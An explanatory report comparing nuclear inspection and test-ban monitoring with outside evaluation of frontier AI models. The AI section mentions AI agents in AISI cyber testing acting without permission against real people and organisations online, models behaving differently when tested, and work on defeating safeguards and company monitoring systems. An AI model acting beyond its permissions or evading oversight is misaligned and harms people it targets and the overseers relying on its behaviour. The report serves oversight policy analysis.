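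Syria is the case in which inspectors learned the least. Its only declared reactor was a small research reactor near Damascus. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert, but the United States did not give the agency the intelligence behind the attack until April 2008. The intelligence included photographs that appeared to show an almost finished reactor resembling a North Korean design. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli missiles. Syria did not let the inspectors return. The agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor in May 2011, nearly four years after the attack.

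### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years and Iran had failed to explain. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. Eight months later it still did not know the new plant's exact location, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

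The most serious gap concerns uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. At 60% enrichment, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to be able to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity within a month. By the end of July 2025 the agency had told Iran that a check was overdue, and by late November 2026 about 17 months had passed without a check.

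Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. An agreement reached in Cairo in September was meant to restore it, but Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the Board asked for regular reports on its uranium. By February 2026 inspectors had returned to every undamaged site at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. The visits stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

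In the meantime, the agency has had some information from satellite images, which can help inspectors decide where to look but cannot measure uranium inside a tunnel. The images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at the bombed enrichment sites, but the agency said it could not confirm the purpose without going there.

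Iran and Western governments disagree about why inspectors still lack access. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), while President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no technical obstacle, and they accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). After an interim US–Iranian deal in June 2026, Grossi said the deal required Iran to give inspectors access, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

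The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that in November Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, and that his report said the agency could not rule out diversion. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but this evidently did not satisfy Iran.

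The agency has been prompt and open about what it does not know. It maintains that Iran has no right to suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but Iran has in practice suspended it at most of its important sites. The agency cannot tell whether the uranium is buried, still in storage or on its way to a hidden plant.

### The Additional Protocol

After 1991 the agency's members accepted that it should check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the changes only required reinterpreting existing agreements. For example, the agency began to ask for the design of a new plant as soon as a state decided to build it, instead of 180 days before material arrived. Wider powers required a new legal text, so in 1997 the Board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement.

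The Protocol first widens what a state must declare. The state has to report its uranium mines, research on making or processing nuclear fuel even if it involves no nuclear material, factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, and trade in sensitive equipment. It also has to describe every building on a nuclear site. Including mines reversed part of an old exemption. Findlay writes in the Microsoft volume that mining companies had pressed governments from the outset to keep natural uranium out of safeguards.

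Inspectors also gain *complementary access* to places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can take environmental samples at these places, and at other locations if they need to resolve a question. With this access, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next door and wiped the walls for samples.

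The Protocol would have helped less with Tarmiya and the Syrian reactor, because someone would first have had to suspect that those sites mattered. Inspectors have no right to roam through a country looking for hidden plants, and the state may restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets. The Protocol also gives them no general right to question scientists and little authority to investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as tests of conventional explosives.

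Most importantly, the Protocol is voluntary. Most states have one in force, but Findlay's list of those without one includes Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Iran signed in 2003, applied the Protocol until 2006 without ratifying it, applied it again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. Inspectors have been unable to visit its centrifuge workshops since, so even before the bombing, the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had set some aside for a secret plant. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities in Iran until Iran implements the Protocol.

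Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe a parallel change in how the agency plans its work. For decades inspectors had applied safeguards facility by facility. Around 2000 the agency began to combine old and new measures into a single plan, and in 2004 it introduced a concept that considers the state as a whole. Evidence about what a country buys, builds and publishes can then affect where inspectors go. But this approach also requires the agency to use outside information, some of the most useful of which comes from spies.

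### Intelligence from member states

Findlay describes the agency as using intelligence from member states only "in extreme circumstances", which include most of the famous cases. American information led inspectors to the calutrons in Iraq, and American satellite images showed that North Korea was hiding a waste site. No member state had presented such material to the agency's Board before it saw those images in February 1993.

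The case for using governments' intelligence is that two hundred inspectors cannot search the world, while a few governments have satellites, informants and intercepted messages. If the agency refused such help, it could not investigate a hidden programme until the programme came to light some other way. Syria shows the harm done when the help comes late. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, criticised the United States for withholding its information and Israel for bombing before inspectors could check it.

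The objections concern the motives of those who supply the intelligence and the fairness of using it. A government with spies can choose which rivals to expose and when, and can protect an ally by saying nothing. The accused state may be unable to defend itself, because the supplier often forbids the agency to hand over the documents. Iran made this complaint about documents from the United States that described weapons research, which Iran called forgeries. Its suspicion was not unreasonable in principle, since in 2003 the agency found that some letters about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. A state may also fear that what inspectors learn at its sites will reach governments that are planning to bomb them.

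In practice the agency handles the problem of forgery reasonably well by treating intelligence as a reason to look and basing its findings on its own measurements. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear equipment in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium particles, which became part of the case that the Board decided in June 2025. People could accept the laboratory result without trusting Israel. But this procedure does not address selective tips, and it works only if the state lets inspectors in while there is still something to sample.

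### Do safeguards deter what they do not detect?

On one reading of this history, safeguards are strong at declared sites and weak everywhere else. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration because they could take samples inside a declared plant. In Iraq, Iran and Syria, the crucial facilities were undeclared, and others found them after the states had been at work for six to seventeen years. Even at declared sites, accounting is imprecise at large plutonium plants, and inspectors can lose track of uranium within days if a state denies them access.

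Defenders of safeguards can reply that the system works mainly by making weapons harder to get. A government that uses its declared material for a weapon risks discovery within months, so it has to build a second supply chain in secret. Iraq spent most of a decade on calutrons. Syria disguised its reactor as an ordinary building and left out the cooling tower that would have given it away. Concealment takes money and time, and each additional supplier or engineer might talk. Even a state that is never caught may therefore get a weapon later than it would have without inspections.

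The deterrent effect of inspections is hard to measure, because most governments probably never wanted a weapon and nobody can count those that considered one and were deterred. Iraq also provides some evidence against relying on deterrence too much. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to make a bomb before anyone could stop it. The war ended the project before Iraq had extracted any. Inspections had steered Iraq away from this fuel for years, but they no longer deterred it once it expected to be at war before the inspectors' report mattered.

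Both readings are probably right. For an early-warning body, however, detection matters more than deterrence. Safeguards may delay a hidden programme by five years, which is a large benefit, but governments can use those years to respond only if they know the programme exists. In three of the four earlier discoveries, governments learned of the programme from defectors, exiles or spies.

### What inspection needs

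Inspectors need to know where to go, and the state's declaration gives them a list of places and a record to compare with what they find. The Additional Protocol lengthens the list, and intelligence can add to it, but no inspectorate has found a way to search a whole country without such a list.

Inspectors also need something they can measure. Uranium and plutonium have mass, emit radiation and leave particles behind. Inspectors can tell from the isotopes how far uranium has been enriched and when plutonium was separated. Because nobody can copy the material, a kilogram diverted to a secret plant should leave the declared plant's accounts a kilogram short, which is why bookkeeping can detect a diversion.

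Finally, inspectors need a legal right of entry that the host continues to respect. The agency learned the most in Iraq after 1991, when the defeated government had to give inspectors access to every site. Elsewhere it has depended on consent, which North Korea withdrew after the first unfavorable laboratory results and Iran withdrew after foreign air forces bombed its sites. A legal right still has some value after a refusal, because the Board can report the refusal as a breach, but inspectors still can't find out what is at the site.

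## Remote monitoring: the nuclear test-ban network

IAEA inspectors need the host country's permission to reach the material they measure. Monitoring for nuclear tests depends much less on permission, because a large explosion sends waves through rock, water and air to instruments in other countries. The CTBTO's International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete, according to the CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). (DPRK means North Korea.) By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of these 337 facilities.

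### Four kinds of sensor

The treaty text in CTBTO (2023) provides for four types of station.

| Sensor | Planned stations | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground, chiefly from underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

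The ground is never still, so analysts must find signals in constant noise. Software compares the average motion over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are *arrays*, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that an array's sensitivity rises in theory with the square root of the number of sensors. An array of 16 sensors could therefore detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single sensor could detect, though the practical gain is smaller.

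Earthquakes and explosions produce fast pressure waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves). For a source several hundred kilometres away, each second between the two arrivals corresponds to roughly 10 km of distance. Computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna match the arrivals at different stations to a common source. Analysts then review the results and search for events the computers missed. About 40% of the events in the final bulletin do not come from the automatic list.

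### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. The sliding puts much more of its energy into S waves and slow surface waves, so analysts compare the strength of the different waves to distinguish the two. They also estimate the depth of the source, which can rule out a test because nobody can dig a shaft 30 km deep.

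The data centre automatically filters out events that fit natural causes, but the events that remain are not necessarily nuclear tests. North Korea's first test was one of ten events on 9 October 2006 that the filter left in, according to CTBTO's *Verification science*.

Comparing an event with earlier ones at the same place also helps. On 27 February 2022, stations recorded a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes there than those of past nuclear tests, and they had good examples of both. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten documented Chinese tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5.

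Analysts cannot tell from seismic waves alone whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces much the same waves. They also need to detect radioactive products in the air.

### From first signal to radioactive gas

North Korea conducted its third nuclear test on 12 February 2013, at 02:57:51 UTC. Member states had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. By about 17:00 the next day they had the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which contains results checked by analysts. The treaty allows 48 hours from the end of the day of the event, so the bulletin was about 31 hours early. According to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013), 94 seismic and two infrasound stations recorded the explosion, and by 15 February analysts had located it to within about 8 km.

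Evidence that the explosion was nuclear took much longer. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive forms of xenon, a noble gas that does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks. Japanese analysts found nothing significant in the first three weeks, according to JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*, and on 12 March the CTBTO still had no xenon that it could attribute to the test. The station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km away, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m 55 days after the explosion. A Russian station at Ussuriysk detected lower levels a few days later.

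Scientists can also use the proportions of the two kinds of xenon to estimate when a nuclear reaction produced them. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and xenon-131m about twelve, so the share of xenon-133 falls with time. The mixture detected at Takasaki was consistent with a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, and weather data showed that the air could have come from the test site. After 55 days, only about one part in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 remains, so a much longer delay could have left too little to detect.

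The CTBTO published the finding on 23 April, ten weeks after the test, while its experts were still ruling out other sources, such as a reactor (CTBTO, 2013). In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) later concluded that the test was the likely source and that the gas had escaped more than once. They could not tell from the gas which fissile material North Korea had used.

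### The record on six tests

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The yields below are estimates by Yao and colleagues, listed in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The 2017 estimate has an uncertainty of more than 40%.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield (kilotons of TNT) | Stations in later analysis | First automatic report | Radioactive gas |
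| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 22 | Under 2 hours | Xenon in Canada after about 2 weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 8 | 61 | 90 minutes | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 14 | 96 | Just over 1 hour | Xenon in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.9 | 11 | 77 | About 1 hour | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 18 | Over 100 | Shortly after detection | None confirmed |
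| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 109 | 134 | About 1 hour | None |

More stations recorded the later tests, partly because the explosions were larger and partly because the network had grown from about 60% complete in 2006 to about 90% in 2016. The area within which analysts could locate the explosion shrank from 880 km² to 109 km². In 2017 they also found a second event, eight and a half minutes after the test and two magnitude units smaller. They ruled out another explosion, and the evidence eventually pointed to a collapsing cavity, according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

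The evidence from gas is much patchier. The CTBTO regards xenon as confirming the nuclear origin of only two of the six tests. After the January 2016 test, stations detected xenon that could have come from it or from elsewhere, according to the CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016).

A report within an hour or two of a test is fast, but a test comes late in a weapons programme. In 2006 North Korea had also announced six days beforehand that it intended to test. The network reliably confirmed how far the programme had come, but governments had to learn about the preparations in other ways.

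### The smallest explosion it can detect

The network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield at Hiroshima, according to CTBTO (2026). The 2006 test is a fair check on this figure because Yao and colleagues estimate its yield at 480 tonnes. It was recorded by 22 stations, although the network was little more than half built.

The network's sensitivity varies by location. Kitov examined the bulletin's record of more than 5,000 events in and around western China since 2003 and estimated that it was complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. The network recorded many smaller events that the bulletin omits. Analysts can find some of them by searching for waves with the same shape as those from a known event nearby, which can lower the detection limit about tenfold.

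A state can also muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the waves that enter the rock. Seismologists call this *decoupling*. In experiments with chemical explosives, tunnel-like cavities weakened the waves by a factor of five to ten, and Kitov thinks a cavity with a radius of about 20 m could hide a test of about one kiloton. The tester must also hide the gas, which can escape through cracks in hard rock. Kitov suggests that a salt deposit beneath thick impermeable layers could contain it fully.

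### Who decides whether it was a nuclear test

Member states have the "prerogative", as CTBTO puts it in an annual report, to judge what an event was. They may use their own satellites and seismometers as well as the network's data.

This arrangement protects the organisation's neutrality. Its staff do not have to accuse a government of testing, so governments have no accusation to block or weaken. A country that distrusts American intelligence can study the same recordings as the Americans. The arrangement probably also makes governments more willing to host stations. Russia's station at Ussuriysk was the closest in the network to the 2009 test, according to CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009). Russia might have been less willing to operate it for a body that could one day pass judgement on Russia.

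The drawback is that the findings are less clear. After the 2017 test, the largest of North Korea's six, the organisation said that the event was "consistent with a man-made explosion" and that nobody could classify it as nuclear without detecting airborne radioactivity, which it never did. The uncertainty caused little trouble because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and had announced this one. If a government denied a test, other governments would have to argue over the recordings.

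The treaty has a procedure for such disputes, but it can't be used until nine more states ratify the treaty, according to CTBTO (2026). Those states are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under the procedure, a member state could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 km², where inspectors would look for trapped gas and other traces. At least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the request, and the council could penalise a state that made a frivolous or abusive one.

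### The disputed event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor, about 720 km away. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion and said China had muffled it in a cavity. The CTBTO then said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates it gave are about 60 km apart. Both events were far below the 500-tonne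 level, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Even an organisation that gives no verdicts can easily seem to have given one. The first CTBTO statement sounded like a rejection of the American claim, whereas the second left the question open. The two are compatible, because the first was about events that the network could identify as a test, and the events in question were too small for that.

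The yield can be roughly estimated by comparison with North Korea's 2006 test, an explosion of about 480 tonnes that had a magnitude of 4.1. The Lop Nor event's magnitude of 2.75 means its waves were about 22 times smaller (10^1.35), which would correspond to about 20 tonnes if the waves grow in proportion to the yield. If a cavity had weakened the waves five- to tenfold, the yield would be between 100 and 200 tonnes. These figures are only illustrative because the rock at Lop Nor is different, but they show how much the estimate depends on whether there was a cavity, which is unproven.

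Independent experts have not settled the question. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian test-monitoring organisation NORSAR, said that the ratios between the waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he could not rule out a natural event. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most occurred during working hours, which suggested mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as a test, and analysts would still have to check them by hand.

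China calls the accusation groundless and says the United States wants a pretext to resume its own testing. The public evidence is too weak to confirm or refute the American claim. On 30 September 2026, the US government set off chemical explosives underground to make low-yield nuclear explosions easier to detect, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of test China allegedly conducted.

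### The Russian stations in August 2019

States own and operate the stations they host, so they can cut off the data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Two days later some of Russia's seven radionuclide stations stopped sending data. By 13 August only two were sending data, though two more had resumed by 20 August, according to Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*.

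Russian officials told the CTBTO about "communication and network issues". Many analysts suspected that Russia was hiding evidence about the weapon. If each station failed independently 5% of the time, five or more of the seven would be down together only about six times in a million. That calculation would not apply if the stations shared a communications fault, but the timing is hard to dismiss as coincidence. In a simulation published by the CTBTO's head, the plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). Both stations were among those that stopped transmitting.

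Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the transmission of data "strictly voluntary". He had a legal basis for saying so, since the treaty was not in force and the explosion was not a nuclear test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, told Reuters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument is more convincing for seismic waves, which spread in all directions, than for radioactive material, which travels with the wind. DW reported on a model in which the clouds stayed almost entirely over Russia, in which case foreign stations might have detected little.

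### Why monitoring from a distance works

The network depends first on a physical signal that crosses borders. A state can weaken the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, but it can't keep a large explosion from shaking the ground in other countries. An AI model can acquire a dangerous ability without producing any comparable signal.

Analysts also need to know what normal readings look like. They can recognise an unusual event near Lop Nor because they have decades of earthquakes, mine blasts and acknowledged tests to compare it with. They also need a baseline for xenon, because reactors release it too. The 2013 readings at Takasaki and Ussuriysk were significant because, as Ringbom and colleagues point out, those stations had never recorded anything like them. A new network would have to spend years collecting such a history.

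Cheating is harder because ownership of the stations is spread across countries. If a government falsified its own station's seismic data, data from stations in neighbouring countries could expose it, and if it switched a station off, it would leave a visible gap. In 2019 other governments could see the gap within days, and the outages drew more attention to an accident Russia had said very little about.

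## What an outside body can learn about AI systems

Outsiders learn that an AI model can break into computer networks from its developer, from tests the developer permits, or after somebody has used the model to do it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the law requires some disclosures, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and says that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

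### Five levels of access

How much an outside body can learn depends on how far the developer lets it in.

| Access | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public use, after release | What any customer can make the model do, including ways round its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards block, and everything about unreleased models |
| Early access, before release | The same, while there is still time to delay the release or prepare for it | Anything that takes longer to find than the developer allows, and changes made afterwards |
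| Access with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who stole it or defeated its safeguards | How often real users would defeat them |
| Access to model internals | Signs that a model is hiding an ability or giving an answer it has reason to doubt | What the company uses the model for |
| Company records and staff | Which models exist, who uses them, what has gone wrong and which test results the company kept back | Whatever nobody noticed or wrote down |

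Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that block many of the rest. If a tester asks a public model to attack a network and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. A warning body needs to know what a model can do without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated technique that defeats the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Testing for such capabilities has its own hazards. In 10 of 122 runs of one AISI test in July, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

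Access to a model's internals means access to its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while working on a request. Researchers can train a second program to predict from the activations whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that outsiders need deeper access to check such a program on a closed model. Ordinary testers send questions and read the answers, but models may behave differently when tested. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

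Records and staff matter because a tester who reaches a model over the internet cannot tell whether it is the best one the company has, or whether the company ran the same test last month and got a worse result. Nuclear inspectors start with a state's accounts of its nuclear material and compare them with what is in the facility, while AI testers usually start with only the model the developer has given them. AISI has gone a little further. In July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

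### What the British institute found

The UK government set up AISI in 2023. It tests the most capable models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In April 2026 it published results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack takes 32 steps, from initial scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting completed steps is a good way to provide early warning because it shows models' progress before any of them can complete the whole attack.

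Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the results were still improving at that limit.

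Ten attempts is also a small sample. If three succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of tests (0.9¹⁰), yet an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. An outside body can treat one success as proof that a model has an ability, but a run of failures is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

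AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the same model saved after further work. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two versions that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability do not always require a new model release. Governments that rely on a test of one version may therefore have outdated information even if the model's name has not changed.

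The hardest test so far came in December. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a better-protected network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started without any passwords for the target network, and had to work out their own methods of attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.)

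AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or human help could improve them. But some of its caveats suggest that the results may overstate what the models can do. The network had automated protection but no security staff, one of the standard Windows defences was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

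Zero Energy is of limited use for early warning because, from the day AISI first used it, the best models could not be distinguished by whether they succeeded. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in the five months that the network took to build. Test designers therefore have to aim well beyond the abilities of current models. They can also keep recording time and cost, which still distinguished the two Astra models after both had succeeded. A fall in cost from $429 to $168 would matter to anyone estimating who could afford such an attack.

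### How Britain lost early access and regained it

All of this depended on permission, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could withdraw it. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government lifted it about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

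Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

Later that month, Politico broke the news of a wider restriction. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant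 to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

The stated reason has some merit, because a government that learns a new model can find holes in its networks needs time to repair them before the news spreads. Two British pilot projects used frontier AI on government systems and found more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. But Britain also needed to repair its systems, and it could not plan those repairs around a model it had not seen.

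The known effect was limited. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not test Mythos 5.1. Nobody has said publicly whether the White House's request was the cause. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

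Iran's refusal to admit nuclear inspectors breached a legal agreement, and the IAEA's board could report it to the Security Council. AISI had no comparable right of access to the models, so it had no breach to report. Its arrangements with the companies also did not protect it from the companies' own government. Britain recovered its access through ministerial lobbying, and Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles had helped. A UN body, or a country with less influence in Washington, could not count on the same result. A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national AI safety institutes.

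Meanwhile the US government was getting more access for itself. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House also planned a classified cybersecurity review. The US government could therefore know more than anyone else outside the companies but be unable to share most of it with other governments.

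### Legal powers and voluntary pledges

An outside body with a legal right to information depends less on developers' goodwill. The European Union has the broadest powers of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions under the EU's AI Act. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

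That same month, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending AI developers binding requests to detail their security practices, according to Euractiv's *EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices* (2026). Written answers are useful, but they still come from the developer. The Commission could get independent evidence by using its power to test a model directly. Even then, it must protect trade secrets, so an international body would not automatically see the Commission's findings.

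In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to use any. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a possible source of information that the company does not control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

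Laws like these mostly require a company to describe what it does. Checking the description is harder, and some developers have offered to let outsiders do so from inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what its competitors did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

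Evaluators who worked inside a company could, in principle, get access to its records and staff, which no model test provides. In September, though, such arrangements had only been promised and had produced no findings. Their value depends much on the terms. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, or who can be dismissed for an unwelcome conclusion, is closer to a consultant than an inspector. An early-warning body would also want the evaluator to be free to contact it directly when something looked urgent.

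### Signals that need no consent

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and test these *open-weight* models. Testers can remove the safeguards and examine the internals without asking the developer. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

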